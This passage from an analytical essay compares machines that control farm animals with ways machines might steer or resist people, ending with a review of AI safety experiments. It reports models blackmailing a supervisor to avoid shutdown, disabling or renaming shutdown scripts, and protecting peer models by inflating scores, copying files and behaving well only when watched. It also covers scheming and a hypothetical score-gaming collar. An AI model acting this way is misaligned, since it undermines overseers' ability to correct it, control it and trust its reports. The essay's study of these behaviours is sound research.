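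Chicken harvesters use a similar idea at much higher speed. A worker who catches 1,000 two-kilogram birds an hour by hand lifts 16 tonnes in an eight-hour shift, and tired catchers may handle birds more roughly. The harvester in Gizmodo's *This Insane Machine Sucks Up Living Chickens* drives through the shed and pulls the birds onto a conveyor belt with long, soft rubber fingers. The belt carries them to drawers at the back. The machine can move up to 5,000 birds an hour, about as many as five such catchers.

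A related machine works in dim blue light because chickens don't see blue well, an engineer named Lee told the trade magazine Food Engineering. The birds don't notice the machine until its fingers are holding them. The drum that carries the fingers turns 20 times a minute, which leaves a bird no time to react. A camera locates the red comb on each bird's head, which shows which way the bird is facing.

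The industry argues that catching chickens by machine is better for the birds as well as the workers. Farm Show's *Chicken Harvester* describes an Irish machine with slow rubber paddles that won awards from animal welfare groups. Its makers claimed that it reduced damage to birds by 40 per cent, and expected that reduction alone to cover the machine's cost of 100,000 dollars. The 40 per cent is the manufacturer's own figure, but the financial incentive to reduce damage is plausible. WATTAgNet, a poultry industry news site, notes that fast catching by hand can leave scratches and bruises, which lower the value of the meat. It adds that automatic harvesters do less damage than they used to, but that few producers have adopted them where labour is cheap.

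A producer who loses money on every bruised bird has a reason to choose gentle machines even if he doesn't care about birds. But he loses money only when the harm affects the product. A bird that is terrified for ten minutes but arrives unmarked loses him nothing, so this incentive can't be relied on to reduce fear except where frightened birds injure themselves.

Of the five responses to resistance, blue light most resembles manipulation, since it works by keeping the bird from perceiving what is about to happen. The bird is probably better off not seeing the machine, because it spends less time afraid, but its calm also makes it easier to slaughter. People who think only suffering matters can welcome the blue light without reservation, while those who think the bird has an interest in staying alive will see it as a kinder way of defeating that interest.

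### Whether the birds resist

In *On the Labour of Animals*, Wadiwel (2018) argues that engineers designed the chicken harvester to deal with the birds' resistance. Catching chickens is dangerous work because they don't want to be caught. Much human work on farms has consisted of forcing animals to do things, as when stockmen drive cattle with whips, and a machine that replaces those workers has to take over the forcing.

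He also explains why farms often do without difficult workers but not difficult animals. A chicken turns feed into meat in its own body, so it is both a kind of worker and the product. Producers can't replace it with a machine, but they can breed it to grow faster and make its resistance less effective. Farmers now slaughter chickens at six weeks instead of 12, and the birds weigh more.

In *Do Fish Resist?*, Wadiwel extends the argument to hooks, nets and fish farms. He argues that this equipment is evidence of resistance, because nobody would have developed it if fish gave themselves up. We can therefore look at the equipment instead of first requiring proof of intention, as people who doubt that fish can resist often do. He draws on the anthropologist Tim Ingold's observation that a slave-driver uses a whip precisely because the slave has a will of his own to break.

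The philosopher Clare Palmer, by contrast, argues that when the most intensive systems leave an animal no possible response, domination replaces the relationship of power, and it makes little sense to speak of resistance. On her view, a harvester has less resistance to overcome the better it works.

Equipment can be weaker evidence of resistance than Wadiwel suggests. Soft rubber fingers would also protect a ripe tomato, which doesn't resist. The blue light is stronger evidence, because it would be pointless if the birds couldn't react to what they saw. We can test any feature of such a machine by asking whether its designers would still want it if every bird were unconscious. They would still want the soft fingers, but they wouldn't need the blue light.

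Wadiwel hopes that talking about resistance will avoid endless arguments over what animals can feel. Guha-Majumdar (2024) also objects, in *What Are Animals Worth?*, that a sceptic can dismiss a struggling fish as acting on instinct, which brings the argument back to what fish feel and understand. This is a serious difficulty for anyone arguing that the fish has a moral claim. It matters less for predicting what machines will do, because a fish that slips out of the net lowers the catch whether it acted from instinct or from a considered wish to live.

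### AI on the farm

The harvester's fingers and the collar's tones don't require artificial intelligence, but farm companies are adding it. Brian Kateman, who campaigns for people to eat fewer animal products, writes in the Los Angeles Times' *The real AI nightmare* that major producers including Tyson Foods, CP Foods and Mowi had begun experimenting with AI by 2024. The uses he lists include feeding animals, monitoring their growth, and controlling their behaviour with sounds or electric shocks.

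A system that watches every animal all day could notice a cough or a loss of appetite before a busy farmer did, so treatment could start sooner. Coghlan and Parker accept that this could help, but they point out that researchers have barely tested whether it does on real farms. They also expect some harm even from systems that work as intended, because better monitoring makes it easier to keep large numbers of animals in close confinement. A system trained on poor data could give the wrong feed or medicine, and perhaps nobody would notice until the animals fell ill.

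Kateman worries about the loss of human workers, as do Coghlan and Parker. An experienced stockman may recognise suffering that a sensor misses, and he can object or stop the line. Kateman expects more automation to leave fewer chances for a sympathetic person to step in, and a farm without workers would have no one to do so. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about soldiers and police officers, whose ability to refuse an order sometimes protects people who can't protect themselves.

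Some machines remove animals instead of controlling them. Coghlan and Parker describe traps in development that use image recognition to identify feral animals and then capture them or spray them with poison. The ecologists behind these traps want to protect endangered species, and the traps let other animals go. The choice between control and removal depends here on whether the people in charge gain anything from keeping the animal, much as it did for the machine and its technician. A farmer buys collars because she needs her cattle alive, but an ecologist who wants feral animals gone has no use for their compliance.

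Monitoring set up to protect animals can also be used to remove them. Coghlan and Parker recount that in 2015 the government of Western Australia issued a kill order for a great white shark. The government knew the shark was nearby only because scientists had tagged it for conservation research.

Animals sometimes defeat the monitoring. In one study, magpies worked together to remove the tracking devices scientists had fitted to them, and the scientists had to stop. Cattle with collars have not managed this, partly because a cow can't easily undo another cow's collar. Animals often need to move freely and act together to resist, and intensive farms restrict both.

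### Where the goal is

In nearly all these cases, the goal belongs to a person or a company. The machines differ in what they measure and in how much of the animal's resistance they detect.

| Machine | Who has the goal | What the machine responds to | Where the resistance is represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual-fence collar | The farmer | Position, direction and speed | Mostly in the design, since the collar registers only movement |
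| Strömbom's simulated shepherd | Whoever sets the destination | The positions of the sheep | In the modellers' rules for how sheep flee |
| Curved cattle chute | The owner of the plant | Nothing | In Grandin's knowledge of what makes cattle balk |
| Chicken-handling drum | The poultry company | The position of the comb | In the engineers' choice of light and speed |
| Trap for feral animals | The ecologists | Whether an image matches the target species | In the design of the trap |

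People chose between giving way, bargaining, threats and removal before they switched these machines on, and the machines don't compare those options themselves. The collar carries out a threat, but it has no stake in whether the threat works, and it would follow the same routine if every cow walked through the boundary. Together, the farmer and the collar come close to meeting the requirements for coercive control, if that idea applies to cattle at all. The farmer has a lasting stake in the outcome and closes off the alternatives, while the collar monitors the cattle and delivers the penalties.

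These machines therefore suggest that people with a goal will use machines to overcome the resistance of animals that have no effective way to object. They are poor evidence that a machine will develop its own reasons to overcome resistance. They also show that the machine needs very little understanding, because the animal does the learning. For example, a collar that registers only position and movement can teach a cow to obey a sound.

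The situation would change if the system chose its own methods. Suppose a learning system's score is the percentage of the day that a cow spends inside the boundary. When a tone sounds before every shock, she grazes right up to the line and strays over it 2 per cent of the time, so the score is 98. The system then learns that if it omits the tone and shocks her unpredictably anywhere near the line, she stays in the middle of the field and the score rises to 100.

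The cow can no longer graze near the edge or predict the shock. Designers could prevent this by fixing the order of tone and pulse so that the system can't change it, or by finding a way to measure her welfare and including it in the score. Present collars warn her first because their makers designed them to. A system free to adjust the warning would keep it only if doing so raised the score.

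## Whether control of animals carries over to humans

How much people should worry about the machines used on farms depends on what carries over from animals to humans. The methods could carry over, if machines can steer people much as they steer livestock. The relation could carry over, if machines come to relate to people as people now relate to horses. An attitude could also carry over, if a machine that has learned to accept the use of less intelligent beings eventually counts people among them. These claims need different evidence, and any one could be true without the others.

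### Steering people without threatening them

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs that learned to steer people's choices. They first trained a neural network on records of people doing a simple computer task, until it could predict what a person would do next. They then trained a second program on this network, because training it on real people would have taken far too long. The second program learned by trial and error, scoring points whenever the simulated person did what the experimenters wanted. The researchers then tested it on new participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid jobs.

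| Task | People in the training data | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | They chose the target square 70% of the time |
| Holding back a key press | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Investing with a program that maximises its own earnings | 232 | 209 | The program earned significantly more than random repayment did |
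| Investing with a program that aims at equal earnings | 232 | 155 | The gap in earnings was smaller than with random repayment |

In the task with the squares, people repeatedly chose left or right, and a smiling face appeared when a choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the program decided which squares would carry a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't favour one by giving it more rewards, and an even split of choices would have been a natural result.

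Simulations show how the program worked around this limit. It first placed a run of rewards on the target square. Once the simulated person was choosing that square regularly, the program rewarded it only occasionally and used up the other square's rewards when that square was unlikely to be chosen. Some simulated people tended to return to the target after one unrewarded try of the other square, so the program learned to place a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

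The key-press task showed people 350 shapes. They had to press the space bar for a common shape and do nothing for a rare one, which appeared a tenth of the time. In this task the program received no information about people's responses and could only choose the order of the shapes. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes, but kept them spread out, since a cluster would probably have made people more careful.

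In the investing task, each person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of them. The experimenters tripled the investment, and a program set the repayment. The program that maximised its own earnings repaid generously at first, which encouraged people to invest, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The same training procedure produced a fair partner when the researchers changed what the program was rewarded for. If someone invested 10 units, the fair program returned roughly 10 of the tripled 30, which left each side with about 20.

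Without making threats, these programs exploited people's tendencies to return to choices that recently rewarded them, lose concentration during a dull task, and trust a partner who has repaid them well.

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a program to steer a standard learning algorithm, and it got that algorithm to choose the target 73 per cent of the time. The same program got the network that imitated people to choose the target only 58 per cent of the time. The program trained for people did even worse against the algorithm, at 55 per cent. Tactics that suit one kind of learner evidently transfer poorly to another, so the schedule of tones and shocks that works on a heifer is probably a bad guide to steering a person. The procedure for finding tactics transfers much better. It needs a record of past choices and something to practise on, and many companies have both.

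The experiments were short, and the participants had little reason to care which square they chose. All three results come from one team, and the effect on key presses was small, at about two extra errors in 350 trials. The results show that a machine can find and use weaknesses in human choice without anyone describing them to it, but not that it could get someone to make a high-stakes decision, such as signing away a house.

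The simulated shepherd's herding rules might carry over to humans more literally, but they depend on frightened animals moving towards their neighbours. A panicking crowd in a narrow street might do something similar. Protesters who can see what the police want may sit down instead, and the rules don't cover how to move a group that does this.

### What people have that cattle lack

Participants in the steering experiments were nearly as isolated as a collared cow, which has no good way of telling the herd about a gap it discovers in the boundary. If several participants had compared their results, they might have noticed that the neglected square carried a reward mostly when nobody chose it.

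People can also think ahead. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that investors may grow cautious because they foresee that a selfish partner will have no reason to repay anything in the last round. A heifer may never connect the tone with the farmer, but people can find out who set the rules they live under and then complain to that person, sue, or organise others to refuse.

These protections are real, but knowing that the controller is a machine may make people less likely to resist it. The Chinese students who played 500 rounds against an extorting program increasingly gave in when they knew it was a program and resisted when they didn't, perhaps because they saw little point in punishing a program.

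Language also helps a controller. A collar has to train each heifer individually, but an employer can frighten a hundred workers with one email about a penalty that none of them has suffered and that wouldn't arrive until next year. People can imagine losing their savings, reputations or relatives, so although foresight helps them organise a strike, it also allows threats to deter them from joining one.

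The law deals with threats better than with steering. The English offence of coercive control requires a serious effect on the victim, and the people choosing between two squares suffered no such effect. A machine that loses points when its owner is taken to court might therefore move from threats towards steering, just as the paddock machine changed its method when the penalties changed. The advantages people have over cattle therefore probably make crude coercion less worthwhile for a machine, but protect people less from methods they don't notice.

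### Whether a cow is coerced or only conditioned

If coercion requires its target to understand a threat, it may be wrong to say anyone coerces cattle. A cow that turns back at the tone meets only some of Nozick's conditions for coercion. She seems to expect a shock if she walks on, and turns to avoid it. But she probably doesn't take the tone as a message from someone who has decided to hurt her if she disobeys.

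Anderson's account is easier to apply to a cow, because a collar could restrain her just as a cell restrains a prisoner who doesn't know why he is there.

An experiment could answer part of the question. Suppose a farmer leads a trained cow across the boundary several times while the tone sounds and no shock follows, then lets her choose whether to cross. If she crosses, her expectation of the shock had been holding her back. If she still turns round, turning has become a habit that no longer depends on what she expects. Neither result would show that she understands a threat, because that also involves the idea of someone who would have left her alone if she had complied.

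The distinction between coercion and conditioning doesn't exactly match the one between people and animals, because people can be conditioned too. The participants whom Dezfouli's program steered knew of no threat and were, if anything, conditioned. Someone who has lived with an abuser for years may avoid certain topics out of habit, no longer thinking about what would happen if she raised them.

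The distinction between conditioning and a threat matters little for the cow, but it matters more for predicting what a machine can do. Conditioning takes repeated contact with each individual, while a threat can work the first time. However, a person who understands a threat can bargain over it, call the bluff or report it, which someone who has merely learned to turn back cannot do.

### Horses, gorillas and cows

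In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day rule the world and that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Boudry and Friederich quote him in *The Selfish Machine?* and also discuss what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the gorilla problem. Gorillas and humans had a common ancestor about ten million years ago, but humans became more intelligent, and the gorillas' survival now depends on what humans decide. Russell asks whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are.

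The historian Yuval Noah Harari compares people to cows, according to the Romanian news article *Distrugerea omenirii de către AI va veni*. He points out that cows can see people but don't know that money exists, although financial markets shape their lives. He fears that within 10 or 20 years people will be equally unable to understand a financial system that AI has built.

These comparisons suggest rather different futures. People breed horses and cattle and control them closely because the animals are useful to them. Gorillas are of no use to most people, and much of the harm they suffer is a side effect of other human activities, such as clearing forest. Harari's comparison could come true without any machine aiming to control anyone, which makes it similar to the account of gradual disempowerment.

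Being useful to a stronger party also has both benefits and risks. According to Boudry and Friederich, people and their livestock account for more than 96 per cent of the weight of all mammals, so usefulness has made cattle very numerous without making them free. Usefulness can also end, and people kept far fewer horses once engines took over most of the animals' work. The technician whose repairs a robot could do more cheaply was in much the same position.

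The gorilla problem is good evidence that a difference in intelligence can leave one species at another's mercy. It is weaker evidence about what machines would do with such an advantage, because they may not share human appetites. Gorillas also couldn't inspect early humans, retrain them or decide which of them would have offspring, whereas people can currently do something like all three to machines.

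### Machines under human selection

Boudry and Friederich base their reply to evolutionary forecasts on this last difference. They mainly respond to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that natural selection will favour selfish AI. He used three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the traits that helped. Competing AI systems seem to meet all three, and natural selection has mostly produced selfish creatures.

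The reply is that dog breeding also meets the three conditions. Breeders have selected many breeds for meekness and obedience, and often kill dogs that attack people or stop them from breeding. The result of selection depends on who does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Present AI systems meet that test because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. GPT-5, for example, did not come about because GPT-4 outbred its rivals. If systems began to copy themselves without supervision, they would "go feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be gravely dangerous.

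They add that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing efficiently. The point extends beyond fighting and killing. The Kelpie in Strömbom's field trial was domesticated, and its job was to frighten sheep. A machine bred for perfect obedience to its owner could likewise frighten tenants or employees, so the reply is much more reassuring for people who own machines than for everyone else.

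In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers further objections from the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They argue that farmers select animals for traits such as milk or fur, which do not affect how easy the animals are to control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, the trait that has kept people in charge of animals. Boudry replies that chess programs have surpassed every grandmaster and are no harder to control than before.

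Chess suits his argument because a chess program gets better at choosing moves, and no move affects its operator. A system that developers select for completing long projects in the real world has to get better at working around obstacles, including people who say no. This doesn't make the system want to escape control, but the skills it would need to escape are among those that developers reward.

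Müller and colleagues also object that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify a published model, and later users may select for models that hold people's attention or evade filters. Boudry replies that dogs and crops never had a central breeder either, and that many breeders with different tastes make it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type. This seems right about convergence, but more breeders also make it more likely that one of them will produce a badly bred system, which is a serious problem if a few such systems can do a great deal of damage.

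The two sides disagree about how close AI development is to feral evolution. Müller and colleagues cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a program picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version and tests the result. Boudry points out that people set the coding tests that decide which agents have successors. He contrasts the Darwin Gödel Machine with Tierra, a digital world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time without anyone choosing the winners. Parasites soon appeared, followed by parasites on the parasites. However, Tierra ran in an isolated environment.

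If feral systems did spread, attempts to delete them would tend to leave the ones hardest to find, as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this and expects a long arms race without a final winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He adds that predators rarely kill off all their prey, but concedes in a footnote that humans are an exception, because they helped to exterminate several species of large mammal. This exception matters because the gorilla problem is about a highly intelligent species among less intelligent animals. He answers that feral machines would also face well-behaved ones working for people.

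A reader of the essay raised another objection to the reply. A child punished for taking biscuits learns not to get caught but likes biscuits as much as before. Training might similarly teach a machine to behave well only while someone can correct it. Boudry replied that the child already wanted biscuits because of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, whereas a machine has no such hidden appetite unless somebody programs or breeds it in.

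The heifer with the collar is like the child because she wanted the long grass before the first shock, and the shocks didn't change that. A machine is like her only if its other training has given it something to want. Developers train systems to finish tasks, and the reader argued that for sufficiently complex tasks the best performers will be systems that really want the result. Nobody has settled whether that is true, and evolutionary history can't tell us. Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave the argument from instrumental goals out of their paper, so even if they are right about selection, Omohundro's chess robot remains a separate problem. Boudry thinks that argument is weak for other reasons.

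### Staying alive and staying on

An animal resists a predator because its life is at stake. People who say machines have a "survival instinct" are comparing them to such an animal, and Peter J. Marshall, a professor of psychology and neuroscience, argued in The Conversation in 2026 that this comparison is misleading. The Romanian news site Digi24 published an account of his argument.

A rabbit works to stay alive even when no fox is chasing it. It breathes, digests, repairs its tissues and fights off infection, and these activities rebuild the parts that carry them out. For example, the rabbit renews the lining of its gut every few days, using food that the lining has absorbed. Marshall takes being alive to be the continuation of this activity, and death to be its irreversible end.

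A running program does nothing comparable. In safety tests, some models prevented a shutdown by renaming or altering the script that would have triggered it. They then continued their task and did nothing more to maintain themselves, because the computers and power supply around them already did that. Switching a program off also needn't be permanent. Marshall concludes that an unfinished task can be enough to make a model resist shutdown, and that we shouldn't automatically read such resistance as self-preservation. Showing that AI systems had evolved wouldn't support that reading either, because natural selection doesn't give an individual rabbit an instruction to stay alive.

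Marshall's argument works well against Harari, who has called survival the most fundamental goal of any agent. It is much weaker against Bostrom, who imagines a mind that would resist shutdown only to keep counting sand. Marshall accepts that resistance to shutdown could be dangerous whatever causes it.

An animal gets hungry again after each meal, so its reasons to resist keep coming back. A machine that resists only for the sake of a task may have no reason to continue once the task is done, so its designers could limit its resistance by giving it a task that ends, which a farmer can't do with a cow. People keep cattle because human bodies need food. A machine has no metabolism, so it would keep people in this way only for the sake of its task, and many tasks don't require any people.

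### Whether a machine would apply our rule about animals to us

Language models learn mostly from human text, and much of that text treats killing and confining animals as normal. People often defend these practices by saying that animals are less intelligent. Some animal advocates worry that a machine might learn from this that more intelligent beings are allowed to use less intelligent ones, and that it would apply this rule to people once it became more intelligent than them.

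The weak step is inferring the rule from the text. Most human writing accepts the use of cattle, but that acceptance is consistent with several rules.

| Rule the machine might learn | Cattle | Human infants | Adults, once machines are more intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People may use other species | May be used | Protected | Protected |
| Anyone may use a being less intelligent than a typical adult human | May be used | May be used | Protected |
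| Any being may use one less intelligent than itself | May be used | May be used | May be used |

Only the last rule threatens adults. Human text contains a lot of evidence against that rule, since almost everyone who eats beef would be horrified to see a baby treated the same way, and a baby is no more intelligent than a cow. For a model trained on all of this text, the first rule should be a better fit, or a messier rule based on kinship and custom. But people often say that intelligence justifies this treatment of cattle, and a model could give more weight to that stated reason than to how people behave.

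The second and third rules are harder to tell apart. They differ only in how they apply to beings more intelligent than people, and no text outside fiction describes how such a being has treated us. Training on the human record can therefore do little to favour one rule over the other. Krakovna and Kramar's argument relies on the same gap between familiar and new situations.

Even a machine that had learned the worst rule would need some reason to act on it, because the rule only gives permission. Most people who think it is permissible to kill a pigeon never do. In the paddock example, the rule would reduce the harm charge, perhaps to nothing, but the machine would still have to gain something by using people.

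The best support for the argument comes from experiments on other subjects, which show that narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws, then asked it about unrelated matters. On a small set of questions they had selected, the model gave answers hostile to people about a fifth of the time, including assertions that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no hostile answers to these questions.

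In a control experiment in the same paper, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model learned to write the same flawed code, but the hostile answers did not appear. It seems to matter whether the training presents an act as harmful and underhand or as legitimate. Most text about farming presents the use of animals as legitimate, so on this evidence it might have little effect on how a model treats people. Training on gleeful or concealed cruelty to animals could have a greater effect.

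Researchers don't seem to have published any experiment in which they trained a model to accept harm to animals and then checked whether it treated people worse. They could do this without much difficulty by training three copies of a model to give the same advice on running a slaughterhouse, one with no justification, one with an appeal to the animals' low intelligence, and one with an appeal to human need. They could then ask each copy how a far more intelligent species should treat humans, and give it tasks in which it would score higher by ignoring someone's refusal. If only the copy trained on the appeal to intelligence became more willing to override people, that would supply the evidence the argument lacks, that a justification for controlling animals can carry over to humans. If all three behaved like the original model, the worry about what machines learn from our treatment of animals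 would look much weaker, at least for models of that kind.

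## What AI systems do when someone stands in their way

When Omohundro described his chess robot in 2008, nobody could test what such a machine would do to a person who obstructed it. Researchers can now place an obstacle in an AI system's way and measure how it responds. Early experiments used simple learning programs for both the AI system and the obstacle. Later ones use language models that can read emails, edit files and send messages.

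### Fighting over apples

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduces a game called Gathering, in which two agents move around a grid and collect apples worth one point each. Each apple grows back after a fixed time. The agents can also fire a beam, which earns no points but removes the other agent from the game for a while after two hits. Each agent was a small neural network that learned by trial and error for 40 million steps and treated its rival as part of the environment.

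The agents learned to shoot their rivals more often when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the patch yields one apple every two steps and two agents share the apples equally. An agent that spends four steps shooting its rival misses about one apple, but if the rival is then out for 25 steps, the agent collects about six extra. If apples are so plentiful that each agent can pick one at every step, the agent misses four apples during the same attack and gains none afterwards.

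When one agent shoots another in Gathering, it removes resistance in a very simple form, even though neither agent has a goal that mentions the other. This fits the narrower claim that an optimiser removes a rival only when removal beats its other options. But the agents can't offer to share the patch or threaten each other, so the game can't show whether they would have preferred bargaining or coercion. The shooting isn't coercive control, because the shooter has nothing to gain from its rival's compliance.

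Researchers still use the game. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) has language models write the agents' strategies and notes that aggression wastes time and reduces total welfare.

### Blackmail before a shutdown

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 language models for what it called agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent pursues its own motivation against its user's instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the best-known scenario. The model can infer from a set of fictional emails that a supervisor plans to shut it down at five o'clock and is having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

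The software developer Simon Willison reproduces Anthropic's chart for five of the models, based on 100 runs each. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in 96 per cent of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79. The system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report Anthropic released with the model, gives a separate figure of 84 per cent.

Anthropic deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals. The rates therefore show that the models would make a threat when nothing else could work, but not that they would choose a threat over an honest appeal with some chance of success.

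Anthropic also ran a version without a conflict of goals, in which the models had no explicit goal and the emails stated that the replacement system would have the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail, according to a passage of the study quoted in a reader's comment on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025). Some reasoned that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others questioned the promise about the replacement or invented a rule that allowed them to protect themselves. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of this came from a desire to survive, poor reasoning or suspicion of the setup, but thought it was probably a combination.

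The threat is coercion on Nozick's account if the supervisor believes it and gives in partly to keep his secret. It comes closer to coercive control than the one-off blackmail of the clerk, because the supervisor could cancel the shutdown today and order another tomorrow, so the model would need his compliance every day. It can also monitor him through his emails. However, it has only one secret to use against him, and the threat stops working once he confesses. It also can't prevent him from asking a colleague for help. The blackmail rates cover single threats, so they don't show whether the models would have kept up the pressure.

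### A shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, tested whether models would resist being shut down when they had no one to threaten. According to Thorstad, 13 models had to solve a series of maths problems, fetching each one with a command. Partway through, the models learned that the next use of the command would shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

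Telling the models to comply with a shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67 per cent when the prompt added that it should comply even if this interrupted its work, and 2 per cent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a different result for Grok 4, whose resistance to shutdown rose from 93 to 97 per cent under stricter prompts. The two accounts probably describe different versions of the test, because Palisade varied the instruction's position as well as its wording. If so, the same instruction can almost stop resistance in one position and fail in another.

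Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that the models didn't know which instruction took priority. They built a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice appeared | 7% |
| A shutdown might come, and it must allow it | 84% |
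| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else, and it should keep requesting tasks | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after its deletion | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

The 7 per cent overstates the problem, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediately requesting the next task as a failure. In many of the failures, the model tried to submit the answers early or save them. Others were more serious, as the model sometimes tried to disable or rename the shutdown script even after the advance warning.

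The fourth row is the best evidence against a survival drive, since the threat of deletion should have provoked one if anything did. o3 and o4-mini also complied fully with the clarified instructions, over 500 runs each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the original behaviour points to a risk of accidents from ambiguous instructions, and is poor evidence that models pursue their own agenda.

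They don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. Palisade's clarified prompts were less effective than theirs even in their own version of the test, and they accept that neither set of results rules out a mild preference to stay on.

Thorstad thinks the experiments offer little support for fears of a catastrophe. They cover a single harmless task, and most of the resistance that remained after Palisade's clarifications came from one model. He also distinguishes what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers once someone has asked it to stop. His dog wants to eat disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when he tells it to. In the original test, Palisade warned the models that a shutdown was coming but did not ask them to accept it.

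This distinction explains the behaviour of o3 and GPT-5 well, since both almost always complied once someone asked, but not that of Grok 4, which kept resisting in most runs after a clear request. A user who relied on one polite instruction would have been able to control most of the models but would have had very little control over Grok 4.

An AI system that disables a shutdown script removes a means of resistance without making a threat, and the user may not know that the script has stopped working. This meets few of the requirements for coercive control, although it would leave the user less able to resist any later demand.

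### Models that protect other models

The blackmail and maths tests concern a model's own shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) examined whether a model would also obstruct another model's shutdown. It tested eight models in scenarios where doing an assigned job properly, such as grading another model's work or clearing files off a server, would get the other model shut down or deleted. Nobody asked the tested models to prevent this, and they had information only about how well they had worked with the other model before.

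All eight AI models sometimes protected another model by inflating its scores, disabling the shutdown process, copying its files to another server, or behaving properly only when they expected someone to be watching. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7 per cent of runs. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of runs when it knew about another model, compared with 1 per cent when it didn't.

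Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly resisted openly. It refused tasks that would lead to a shutdown, called them unethical, and argued that its partner deserved an appeal. The user kept her power because she could still see the resistance and carry out the shutdown herself. Inflated scores are more dangerous to her control, because she would be relying on false information when she decided to keep the other model running. Under Clark's test, that is capture, even though nobody has threatened her.

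A later replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, supports the direction of these results but not their size. Its results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with their original setup, perhaps because Google had altered the model. The 99.7 per cent figure is therefore best treated as a result for one version of one model.

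The replication also replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose his job after a low score. Across four models, the AIs did not protect the employee significantly more or less than they protected the other AI. This makes it much less likely that the models were siding with machines against people. They may have been too reluctant to harm anyone they had worked with, a more sympathetic motive that still leads to a false report.

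### What explains the resistance

If instrumental reasoning explains the resistance, models should resist more when they have an explicit goal. *SchemeArena* (2026) tested this in scenarios where models could scheme, which roughly means working covertly against the people in charge. It added goals and pressure to the scenarios separately. With an explicit long-term goal in the prompt, four older models schemed in 74 to 81 per cent of runs. Adding pressure to the goal changed little, and some scheming occurred with neither.

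Kahn also describes research that Google DeepMind published in March 2026. When the researchers removed language stressing the importance of achieving the goal, scheming and sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing. They noted that businesses almost never include such language in their prompts. However, the prompts in the study by Potter and colleagues didn't include it either, and blackmail in Anthropic's tests required neither an assigned goal nor a conflict of goals. Goals in the prompt are evidently a strong cause of resistance, but not the only one.

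Confused priorities explain some tests better than others. If a model resists because it doesn't know which instruction comes first, stating the order should stop the resistance, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But according to *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, the blackmail continued when Anthropic put explicit safety warnings in the prompt. The written reasoning of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also counts against confusion. In the replication of Potter's study, it noticed a conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead in 99 per cent of the transcripts in which it misbehaved.

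A reader of Rajamanoharan and Nanda argued that confusion and instrumental reasoning are compatible explanations. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish its maths problems has worked out that it can't finish them while it is off, which is Bostrom's argument on a small scale. One of the researchers replied that this reasoning starts from a task the user has just assigned. The user can also tell the model that shutdown takes priority, whereas a model that carried its own long-term goal from task to task might ignore that instruction. The reader answered that a machine that works out in every new task that it needs to stay on will behave much like one that always valued staying on.

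The researcher and the reader disagree mainly about whether people can rely on such added instructions. The results for o3 and GPT-5 support the researcher's view, and those for Grok 4 support the reader's. Users also have to anticipate the problem, because an instruction to accept shutdown doesn't forbid the model from blackmailing anyone or altering another model's score.

### Acting out a story

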